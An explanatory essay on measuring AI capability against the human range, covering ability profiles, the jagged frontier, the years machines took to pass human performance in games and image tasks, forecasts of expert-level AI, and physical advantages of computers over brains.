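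People score surprisingly low on this scale. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments. In one, people read the start of a passage and guessed the next token. In the other, they judged which of two tokens was more likely to be the real one, which gave an estimate of human log-perplexity. People did worse in both than even GPT-3 Ada, a small model that was already old at the time. By this measure, AI passed human level almost unnoticed, years before ChatGPT.

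Practice would probably have improved people's scores, as it did when people retook Ayumu's memory test. The models had trained on billions of words of this task, while the people were new to it. People also have little reason to care whether a sentence continues with "big" or "large", but a model is penalized as much for misjudging that as for getting a fact wrong. Even with a generous allowance for practice, people would still rank among the early language models, which were far worse than people at almost any paid work.

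## Describing an AI by a profile of abilities

OpenAI's o3 ranks above GPT-4.5 on Epoch's index but below it on log-perplexity. A profile, which lists a separate score for each ability and gives no total, can record both results. Researchers have proposed several kinds of profile for AI. They differ in which people set the standard for each ability and in whether the scale continues above it.

### Ten abilities from human psychology

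In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that at least matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this testable, they used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of data on how test scores correlate. They chose ten broad abilities, specified tasks for each, and made each ability worth 10% of the total score. A system that scored 100% would count as AGI.

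| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

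GPT-5 has 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, literacy and mathematics, but only 8 of the 30 for the three kinds of memory. It got nothing for storing new memories, which the tasks test with requests such as recalling yesterday's grocery list. Neither model got any of the four points for avoiding made-up facts. (GPT-4's zeros for vision and hearing are less interesting, because it couldn't take in images or sound at all.)

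On the definition's website, Hendrycks and colleagues give scores only for these two models, both of which are now well behind the best models. In October 2025, they thought a model was unlikely to score 100% within a year.

They also warn against relying on the total. A system could score 90% with no long-term memory, a condition they compare to amnesia. Equal weights are only one reasonable choice, and even with equal weights the result depends on the kind of average. GPT-5's ten scores have an ordinary average of 57%, but their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is zero because one score is zero. The ordinary average suits work in which strengths can make up for weaknesses, and the geometric mean suits work that needs every ability.

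An AI's strengths often make up for its weaknesses, at least for a while. For example, developers can have a model reread a full record of what has happened so far each time it responds, so that a large working memory substitutes for long-term storage. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion". They think it uses a lot of computation, fails on tasks that take days or weeks, and makes AI look more general than it is.

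The score can show where an AI falls short of people but not how far it exceeds them, because the maximum is set at the level of a "highly proficient" adult who has mastered all ten areas. This is a stricter standard than a college degree, but still a human one. GPT-5 already gets full marks for mathematics, where the tasks go up to calculus, and a model that could help prove the Riemann hypothesis would get the same ten points.

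### Levels of AGI

Levels of AGI, an earlier scheme proposed by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues in *Position* (2023), does include superhuman ability. Its table classifies a system by how well it performs and by whether it is narrow or general.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
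| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of people | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

"Skilled" means that a system is compared only with adults who have the relevant skill, such as fluency in English for an AI that writes English. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI might be superhuman at some of them. In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI, because these systems were competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most other tasks.

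They didn't propose a benchmark or say what share of the tasks counts as "most", so two people could put the same model at different levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports another objection, from the researchers Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who thought "narrow" and "general" were too crude. Their alternative has five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are.

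Levels 1 to 4 all lie within the human range, and level 5 covers everything beyond it. This is almost the reverse of Yudkowsky's drawing, which places people in a short stretch of the line and leaves most of it for machines. But the table doesn't show that the human range is long, because percentiles, like IQ scores, indicate only rank.

Genewein and colleagues needed a higher bar for superintelligence than level 5, the top level in Levels of AGI. They require a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Level 5 would also include a system that was only slightly better than the best individual at each task.

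Google DeepMind, where most of Morris's co-authors worked, has since published a more detailed plan, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It divides thinking into ten faculties, including attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). An AI's score on each faculty would be the percentage of people it beats in a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school, not adults with a particular skill.

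The change of standard can matter a lot. Suppose 5% of the sample can read Japanese. An AI that read it badly would be above the 90th percentile of the whole sample but near the bottom among people who know the language.

Burnell and colleagues complain that earlier tests, including Hendrycks's, lack robust comparisons with people. The criticism is fair, but the only profiles in their own paper are of three hypothetical systems, and they acknowledge large gaps in the available tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

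### General scales of task demand

We can describe a weightlifter by the percentage of people who lift less, or by the kilograms on the bar. The percentage can't exceed 100, but the kilograms can keep rising past the strongest person's lift. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to measure thinking on scales that, like kilograms, don't stop at the best human. They built on a list of abilities that one of them, José Hernández-Orallo, had helped design.

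Of the 18 scales, eleven are for cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five are for areas of knowledge. The other two are for features that make a task harder without requiring more ability, namely how unusual the task is and how much work it involves. For example, a model that gets 95% of simple sums right will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

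Each scale has written descriptions of the levels from 0 to "5+", with three sample questions per level. In a well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Asking where Sally will look for the marble might be level 4 for understanding other minds, because the answer depends on Sally's false belief, but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

A language model reads the description of each scale and rates how much of that ability a question demands. *Scales++* (2025), which reuses most of the scales, names GPT-4o as the rater. Zhou and colleagues collected ratings on 18 scales for 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, or 289,944 ratings in total. They compared the model's ratings with people's to check that the descriptions were clear.

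To measure an AI's ability, researchers give it the questions and plot how often it succeeds at each level of demand. Its success rate normally falls as the demand rises. They usually define its ability as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Epoch's index uses the same convention, but its scores come from fitting many models together, whereas a score on one of these 18 scales doesn't depend on which other models the researchers tested.

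Comparing an AI's abilities with a task's demands gives a prediction of whether the AI will succeed. In Zhou and colleagues' example, an AI has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The AI should fail, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the AI has only 2. Comparing averages would give the opposite prediction, since the AI's average ability is 2.25 and the task's average demand is 1.25.

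The researchers also trained a program to predict from the demand ratings whether each of 15 language models would answer a given question correctly. It did better than programs that made predictions from the text of the question, especially on tasks and benchmarks that were new to it. A benchmark average is much less useful for predicting individual answers. DeepSeek-R1 got 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition, but that figure doesn't show whether the model will solve a particular problem, even one we know is easy.

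The profiles also showed that models improve in different ways. Scores for knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason step by step were better at logic and mathematics and, more surprisingly, at understanding other minds. A single score would have combined these two kinds of progress.

These scales have no top in principle, but the descriptions stop at "5+", so researchers would have to define further levels to distinguish one superhuman ability from another. They would also have to judge the demands of tasks that neither people nor the rating model can do, which may be hard. Nothing in the method makes human level a special point on any scale. Researchers have to give people the same questions to find out where people fall on each scale.

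### The jagged frontier

AI profiles have been known to be uneven for decades. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that high-level reasoning could be easier for machines than basic perception. The current name for this unevenness dates from 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier" based on an experiment with management consultants. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

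The models in that experiment are long out of date, but users still face the same difficulty. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if users can't tell in advance where it will fail. Small changes in wording or format can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

In 2026 Morris and colleagues proposed an index of jaggedness. For each task, they calculate how many standard deviations a model is above or below the human average, then take the standard deviation of those results across tasks. A model scores zero if it is equally far ahead of people on every task, or equally far behind.

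With only two tasks, the index is half the difference between the two scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 on visual puzzles, which gives an index of about 1.5. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47, which gives 0.91. The index fell because the newer model improved much more on the visual puzzles than in mathematics. Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration of the method.

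The index itself is also a problem because, to stop extreme scores from dominating, it counts any lead of more than three standard deviations as three. Suppose an AI's best ability goes from 3 to 6 standard deviations above people while its worst goes from 1 below to 0.5 above. The real gap grows from 4 to 5.5, but the index shows it shrinking from 4 to 2.5. An AI more than three standard deviations above people at everything would look perfectly smooth, however uneven it was.

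Unlike the Gemini results, the ten scores from Hendrycks and colleagues became more uneven in the newer model. Their standard deviation rose from 2.7 points for GPT-4 to 3.1 for GPT-5, even though GPT-5 had reached the maximum score on two abilities. GPT-5 scored higher on most abilities but still scored zero on one. These points aren't units of human variation, so the comparison with the index is rough.

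Individual weaknesses can disappear quickly. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, two leading models scored 0.43% and 0.18% on a set of puzzle games. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had almost completely solved the same games with the help of software that improved its memory. But Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* points out that Astra lost what it had learned in a game when the run ended. Astra also scored far lower without the software, which suggests that memory was still a weak point, as it was for GPT-5.

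Larger models won't necessarily have more even abilities. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that scaling up can preserve the unevenness if training keeps pushing some abilities harder than others. On this theory, some lasting gaps may exist because training neglected those abilities, not because AI can't acquire them. *Cognitive Dark Matter*, which still found clear gaps in August 2026, proposes filling them by training AI on data about how people think as well as on what they produce.

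Morris and colleagues expect the frontier to stay jagged, though they allow that a sufficiently advanced AI might repair its own weaknesses. The evidence so far is mixed. AI's weaker abilities are improving towards human level and often past it, especially once developers work on them. But the gap between its best and worst abilities may not be shrinking, because the best ones are improving too.

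### Forecasting and deciding with a profile

A single score is often better than a profile for forecasting the overall pace of progress. Language models' scores on standard benchmarks correlate strongly, so a forecaster who uses one number loses fairly little information and can extend one trend instead of ten noisy ones. A profile also requires far more testing of both people and machines.

A profile of abilities is useful when a job needs several abilities at once. Suppose a job needs three abilities, and AI reaches the required levels in 2027, 2028 and 2035 (these dates are invented). The average date is 2030, but AI can't do the whole job until 2035. Some dangers require only one ability. If the ability that arrives in 2027 is finding flaws in the software that runs power grids, a forecaster who relies on the average will expect the danger three years too late. Morris and colleagues therefore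 recommend tracking both the minimum level an AI reaches across abilities and the individual abilities that rise well above it.

People can also read the same profile differently. Coey (2026) notes in *On Jaggedness* that some people judge AI by its best performance and others by its worst, and that this affects how fast they think it is improving. Unlike a single score, which hides this disagreement in its weights, a profile makes it visible, though it doesn't resolve it.

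A profile also depends on which abilities are chosen for it. Hendrycks and colleagues give 20 of their 100 points to working memory and speed, which Zhou and colleagues think reveal little about AI. GPT-5 got 7 of those 20 points, so leaving them out would raise its score from 57% to 62.5%. Lists drawn from human psychology also tend to omit abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues mention AI systems that perceive their surroundings by laser, but their own list of ten faculties doesn't include this ability.

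It is not yet clear how well ability scores predict performance in practical work. Burnell and colleagues expect an AI that is bad at planning to struggle with long tasks, but they say researchers still have to establish such links. They advise anyone deploying a system to test it first on the actual work. For a hospital, that means testing the system on the hospital's own scans, even if its profile looks good.

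## How wide the human range is and how fast AI crosses it

A profile compares an AI with people on each ability at one moment. Results over many years can also show how long AI took to go from the level of a weak human performer to that of the best. If the human range is as short as Yudkowsky drew it, AI should have crossed it quickly compared with the time it took to reach the bottom of that range.

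### Six tasks

AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the future of AI, measured how long machines took to cross the human range on five tasks where they had caught up with people. For each task, Katja Grace or Rick Korzekwa chose one standard for a beginner and another for a strong performer, then counted the years between the dates when a machine first met each. Their colleague Aysja Johnson did something similar for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the back of the eye.

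| Task | First attempt to lower standard | Lower to upper standard | Upper standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 years | 49 years (1957–2006) | Highest human rating |
| English draughts | 4 to 10 years | 33 to 38 years (to 1994) | World champion |
| Go | Under 19 years | Over 30 years (to 2017) | Top-ranked player |
| StarCraft | About 0 years | About 20 years (1998–2018) | A strong professional |
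| Image classification | Over 14 years | 3 years (2012–2015) | One practised person |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Started near the top | 20 years (1996–2016) | Eye specialists |

In all four games, AI took longer to cross the human range than to reach it, the reverse of what the ladder suggests. The dates are rough, though. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) infers beginner level partly from a 1956 television demonstration and calls its data somewhat unreliable. Its end date is the year the program Chinook became world champion, after the reigning champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew from their match because of cancer. The six games they had played were all draws, and Chinook never won a match against him.

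*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses 2017 as the year AI surpassed the best human players, because AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, that year. A short match can't show who is stronger overall, but that October a new version won 89 of 100 games against the version Ke had faced.

StarCraft is a war game in which both sides give orders at the same time, as fast as they can. Korzekwa (2020) based the start date on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The end date is when DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat MaNa, a strong professional but not the best player in the world. Within a year, AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of human players, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019). Many observers complained that AlphaStar had won because it could give orders faster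 and more precisely than any person. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thought they were mostly right. A stricter speed limit would therefore have made the end date later.

An error of a few years matters little when a crossing takes decades. A separate project, *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, found a similarly long crossing in limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker. Programs took 18 years, from 1997 to 2015, to go from better than average to unbeatable.

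Image classification looks much more like Yudkowsky's drawing. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) used a contest in which a program gets five guesses at the label of a photograph. The lower standard was 81%, the median score of five people who tried it without training. The upper standard was 94.9%, the score of one person who had learned many of the 1,000 categories. AI took three years to get from the lower standard to the upper one, but that is the distance between a casual attempt and a practised one, not between the worst and best people. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* instead treated the practised person's error rate as average, and counted four years for AI to go from twice that rate to half of it.

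Even this crossing may have been less complete than it looked. Karlsson's *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition* describes a later study that allowed several correct labels per picture and separated objects from plants and animals. The median person then scored 99% and the best AI model 95%. People had lost points mainly on fine distinctions, such as the breed of a dog.

Diabetic retinopathy is the exception, because the first program was already close to the specialists. In Johnson's comparison, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, specialists on average caught 82% of cases and correctly cleared 95% of healthy patients. The first program, from 1996, caught 88.4% but cleared only 83.5%, so it raised more than three times as many false alarms. In late 2016, Google's program caught 97.5% and cleared 93.4%, on a par with the eight specialists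 in its test. Johnson describes the delay as about ten years, although the two programs are twenty years apart.

Matching specialists on stored photographs was also easier than working in a clinic. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports that a later system in Thailand performed as well as specialists but rejected 8% to 39% of the images, partly because of poor lighting.

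### Chess ratings and the trouble with years

Johnson's case shows why years are a poor measure of the human range. Programs took twenty years to cover a gap of a few percentage points, while image classifiers covered a larger gap in three years. Measured in years, eye specialists would seem to differ more from one another than people differ at naming pictures, which would be an odd conclusion.

For chess we can separate distance from time, because players have ratings. If one player's Elo rating is *d* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

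E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The stronger player's expected score, E, is 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91, with a gap of 400 points, and 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.99, with a gap of 800. Every extra 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, as in Playground's ratings of robot controllers. E depends only on the gap, so a 100-point gap gives the same expected score between two beginners as between two grandmasters.

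AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner's Elo rating at about 800 and the highest human rating, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014, at 2882. The range is therefore about 2,080 points wide. The Elo formula multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten for every 400 points, so taken literally it makes Carlsen a favorite over the beginner by about 160,000 to 1.

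In 1957 the first complete chess program had a rating of about 800. In 2006 the program Rybka had a rating of 2902. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 doesn't count as the crossing, because one match can't establish a higher rating. Programs had therefore gained 2,102 points in 49 years, or about 43 a year. If they had gained 430 a year, they would have crossed the same range from beginner to Carlsen in under five years. So a long crossing can mean a wide range, slow progress or both.

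Progress in computer chess didn't slow down when programs passed the best human. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558, which was 656 points higher than Rybka 14 years earlier, a gain of about 47 points a year.

Human and engine ratings can't be compared exactly, because they come from different pools. The Elo formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 300 points to everyone in a pool would leave every prediction the same. The top players on the website Lichess have ratings above 3100 for very fast games, but that doesn't make them stronger than Carlsen was in 2014. Rybka's 2902 comes from a Swedish list of computer programs and Carlsen's 2882 from tournaments between people, so a lead of 20 points means very little. But at 43 points a year, even an error of 200 points would move the crossing date by less than five years.

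The evidence for the early figures is weaker. The rating of 800 comes from a diagram in a book by Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts couldn't find his source. The Swedish list starts only in 1984, when the best program had 1631 points, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. From then until 2006, programs gained about 58 points a year.

The upper end of the human range isn't fixed either. Grace suspects that Carlsen's record is higher than it would have been without chess programs, because top players learn from them. In *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, Bilalic and Vaci (2024) analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite players, and they also think AI has arguably improved human play.

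The same results can show progress speeding up or slowing down, depending on the measure. The programs that AI Impacts used to trace progress on ImageNet had error rates of 28.2% in 2010, 15.3% in 2012 and 4.5% in 2015. Gains in accuracy slowed from about 6.5 percentage points a year to 3.6, but the share of remaining errors eliminated each year rose from about 26% to 34%. Constantin (2017), in *More on progress in image recognition*, had first said that progress was slowing, then decided that the logarithm of the error rate was a better measure. Accuracy has to flatten out as it approaches 100%, however good the programs become.

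How fast AI crosses the human range also depends on whether we time a whole field or a single program. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and went from random moves to far above any human within hours. The discussion post *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* doesn't count this as a fast crossing, because the first programs at the level of a weak player appeared decades earlier. That is the right way to describe the history of chess. But the post acknowledges that the hours of self-play may be a better guide to how fast future systems will cross the human range, and they are surely a better guide for someone supervising the training of a new AI.

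### Grace's argument and Alexander's puzzle

The years are most useful for comparing periods within one task. If progress on draughts was roughly steady, the time programs spent below beginner level and the time they spent above it show the relative sizes of those two ranges of ability. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, whose argument Scott Alexander credits to Grace, concludes from the games that the human range is large relative to the range below it. It makes no claim about the size of the range above.

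AI Impacts also cites a 1957 study of research laboratories, in which the most productive scientists often published at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. These examples are less persuasive than the evidence from games, because the number of papers a scientist publishes also depends on opportunity, and a score of zero on very hard problems doesn't mean zero mathematical ability. AI Impacts says it isn't clear how much of such gaps comes from general ability rather than learning or other skills.

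*How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* suggests that in many fields the median practitioner is much closer to a beginner than to the best in the world. In chess this is only partly true. AI Impacts quotes a rating of 1500 for the average player, which is 700 points above a beginner and almost 1,400 below Carlsen.

Grace uses mutations to explain why similar brains can perform so differently. Every generation acquires some new harmful mutations, and natural selection takes time to remove them. If many of these mutations affect thinking, people will differ in ability because their brains have different faults. This can happen however hard it would be to design a better brain. AI Impacts notes that "you can often make a machine worse by breaking a random piece", but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to build.

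This undermines the ladder argument's step from similar designs to similar abilities. But it also limits what Grace can conclude. If people would vary a lot in any case, a wide range among them is weak evidence about how hard it is to make a human-level AI smarter. AI Impacts accepts this, and says we can't infer much about the future pace of AI until we know why people differ.

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's drawing convincing and used AlphaGo to support it in his 2016 FAQ. A year later, Grace's data persuaded him that AI's crossings of the human range had been slow. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), on his blog Slate Star Codex, he tried to reconcile these slow crossings with the enormous difference in intelligence between a person and a mouse. He thought mutations could explain why people vary, but not why that variation should look large compared with the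 gap between a mouse and an average person.

Chess may use little of the human brain's power. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only the game Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it does only a couple of operations per second. Our brains may similarly have evolved for other work and have to imitate a chess computer very inefficiently. On this view, strong players have found a way to use more of the brain's power. A mouse's brain can't do the imitation at all, so mice can't be placed on the chess scale.

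This fits the early chess programs well, since a program that could play at all was already as good as a beginner. It would also explain why image classification was different, because our brains did evolve to recognise things. But Alexander himself offered driving as a counterexample, since it also relies on sight and coordination. In 2017 he thought self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

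Self-driving cars might have been far better than people at some parts of driving, such as reacting quickly, and far worse at others, such as coping with ice. This jagged profile would have put their average in the human range, even though hardly any single ability was there. Alexander thought this explanation was true but insufficient, because he still found it surprising that averages landed in the human range so often.

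A reader of the essay suggested that part of this arises because people arrange contests only where both sides have a chance. Nobody holds a competition between humans and computers at filling in spreadsheets or charming voters. Tasks that machines mastered almost at once therefore never get a case study, which biases the sample towards slow crossings. AI Impacts admits that it hadn't properly looked into arithmetic, for example. The sample is also biased the other way, because a list of completed crossings leaves out the tasks on which AI was still stuck.

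Alexander's remaining suggestion was that the everyday picture might be right. He invented a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that took five years to reach the chimp would, at the same speed, need another 45 to reach Einstein. His evidence was brain size, which ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in a sample of 46 men and ranges from 275 to 500 in chimps. The spread among the men was almost as large as the gap between the smallest of their brains and a chimp's. Alexander acknowledges that brain size is a weak guide to intelligence within a species, so this shows only that the idea isn't absurd.

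If Alexander is right that the human range is wide, AI would need a long time to cross it at a steady speed. But evolution would have produced that whole range very quickly, which suggests that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design works. Alexander compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent and then easy to make bigger. He noted that this didn't match the AI of 2017, when every improvement to a chess program or a self-driving car took a lot of work. It fits language models better, since they have gained a great deal from more data and computing power.

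### Language models on the same scale as people

Chess programs can only play chess, so their slow progress may be a poor guide to systems that learn many things at once. For these we need a scale that covers many tasks. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The researchers collected published human scores on benchmarks for AI models and entered each group of people as if it were another model. They then drew a straight line through the results of the best models over time to find when AI passed each group. (The units here differ from those of Epoch's published index.)

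| Group | Capability | When AI reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Average people, mostly online workers | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalists, educated in another field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain experts, at PhD level | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performers | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

On this scale, the distance from experts to top performers is as large as the distance from average people to experts. AI would cross the whole range in just under five years, a tenth of the time it took in chess. AI research began in the 1950s, so machines spent more than six decades below average people on general technical questions before they started to cross. Yudkowsky predicted this pattern of a long period below the human range followed by a fast crossing.

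A quick crossing doesn't prove that the human range is narrow, because AI progress hasn't been steady. Companies have spent far more on AI since 2022 than anyone did in the decades before, so AI could have crossed the range quickly because progress sped up. The reason may not matter much to people who have to prepare for the next AI system, since they have the same few years either way.

The human scores are also inconsistent and few, with only two to four for most groups. Two sets of experts took the same science test, GPQA Diamond, and scored 69.7% and 81.2%. The "top performer" level is based on only two results, one from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the other from a top player of GeoBench, a test of recognising where a photograph was taken. The forecast's 95% interval, May 2027 to March 2028, does not account for uncertainty about how good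 top performers are.

The most serious problem is that the researchers had to remove 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mainly ones that are easy for people and hard for AI. With all 38 included, average people ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts, largely because average people had taken the common-sense tests while experts had taken the hard scientific ones. When the researchers filled in some of the missing scores with guesses, most of the expert groups moved back above average people. The dates therefore apply to technical and scientific questions with definite answers. The lab says they don't show that AI can replace experts at work, and one reader objected that average people clearly still have jobs.

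### The forecast and the mathematics of 2026

GPT-5 was the strongest model in the lab's data, with a score of 2.81, and the lab considered elite individual performance out of reach for now. One of the two hardest benchmarks the lab used was FrontierMath, a set of original problems by professional mathematicians. Its hardest part, Tier 4, began with 50 problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, each drawing on weeks of their own research. Epoch AI, which runs the test, had suggested that AI might not solve some of these problems for decades.

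Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% when it appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said that previous AIs had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

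The scores in between show that the rise wasn't sudden. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed another 7 in June 2026. If the original answers to all 19 were wrong, even a perfect model would have scored only about 60% on the old version. OpenAI reports 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version, so some of the jump from 38% may be due to the corrections.

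OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to most of the original Tier 4 problems. That is a reasonable cause for suspicion about its models' scores, but GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems Epoch had withheld (55%) than on those OpenAI had (25%).

The climb from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months doesn't by itself show that AI crossed the human range, because these percentages don't measure how people would do. The closest comparison is in Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*. About forty strong mathematics students and specialists, in eight teams, had four and a half hours for 23 questions from the easier, original part of the test. The model o4-mini answered 22% correctly, more than the average team but less than the 35% for all the teams combined. Tier 4 is harder and covers many branches of mathematics, so probably no single mathematician could get close to Astra's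 score in a few days.

In mathematics, AI reached the level of top performers about a year ahead of the forecast. It had also gone beyond test questions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's October release of results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 its model had tried, and rates at least three of them "Fields Medal level". A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

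The forecast is for an average across technical benchmarks, so mathematics alone can't refute it. But it is easy to see how its date could be a year too late. The lab's straight line rises by about 0.82 units a year. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, AI had 1.72 units to go, which would take about 25 months at that speed. At twice the speed, it would have arrived around September 2026, when Astra finished Tier 4.

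Epoch has already moved on to harder problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, and gave five AI systems a budget of $300 for each. Astra solved two, and the other four systems solved none. The test has no human score, because nobody had solved any of the problems when they were chosen.

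## Reasons to expect ability above the best humans

Chess programs have been stronger than any person for about two decades, and AI reached the level of top performers in mathematics about a year earlier than forecast. These could be special cases, but human brains work under physical limits that machines don't share, so there is reason to expect that machines could exceed the human range in other fields too.

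### Brains and chips

Bostrom compares brains and computers in *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a discussion guide to the book, computer components are about ten million times faster than neurons and can exchange signals about two million times faster. The table lists the rough figures behind these ratios and some other differences.

| | Human brain | Computer |
|---|---|---|
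| Speed of a basic unit | About 200 signals a second | About 2 billion steps a second |
| Speed of signals | Up to 120 metres a second | Up to 300 million metres a second (light) |
| Size | About 1.3 litres, to fit in a skull | Can fill a building |
| Power | About 20 watts | About 1,000 watts for one AI chip, and thousands can work together |
| Copying | Each person has to learn from scratch | A trained model copies like any other file |

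Slow signals would limit a brain's size even if the skull didn't. If two parts of a mind have to exchange a signal and a reply within a hundredth of a second, they can be at most 60 centimetres apart with nerve signals travelling at 120 metres a second, or 1,500 kilometres apart with signals travelling at the speed of light.

A brain also has only one lifetime to learn in. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for 70 years would get through about 3 billion words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, which is more than 3,000 such lifetimes of reading. Needing so much text is partly a weakness, since people learn to write from far less, and the model would score lower on Chollet's measure because of it. But every copy of the model has everything it learned, whereas a medical school has to teach each student from the start.

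Components that are ten million times faster than the brain's don't make thought ten million times faster, because the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons work at the same time and a language model needs billions of calculations for each word. Even so, a chatbot that writes 100 words a second is about 40 times as fast as a person speaking at 150 words a minute, which is enough to fit a 40-year career of talking into a year.

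Speed helps only with the thinking part of a job. If a project takes ten months of thought and two months of waiting for laboratory results, a mind that thinks 100 times faster finishes in 2.1 months, less than six times as fast. Speed also doesn't help with problems that a mind couldn't solve at any pace. Vinge asked in *Technological Singularity* whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

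### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom separates these advantages into three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. His example is a simulated human brain that runs 10,000 times faster than a real one and could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, like a vastly larger and better-organised version of today's scientific community. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, just as people can discuss physics and chimps can't.

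*Superintelligence 5* compares working faster with adding more people, using the example of searching the internet for a fact. A person who works ten times faster finds the fact in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately find it only a little sooner than one. Adding people helps most when they can divide the work. A group may also know more than any one member, though a single fast mind could learn several subjects and try several approaches.

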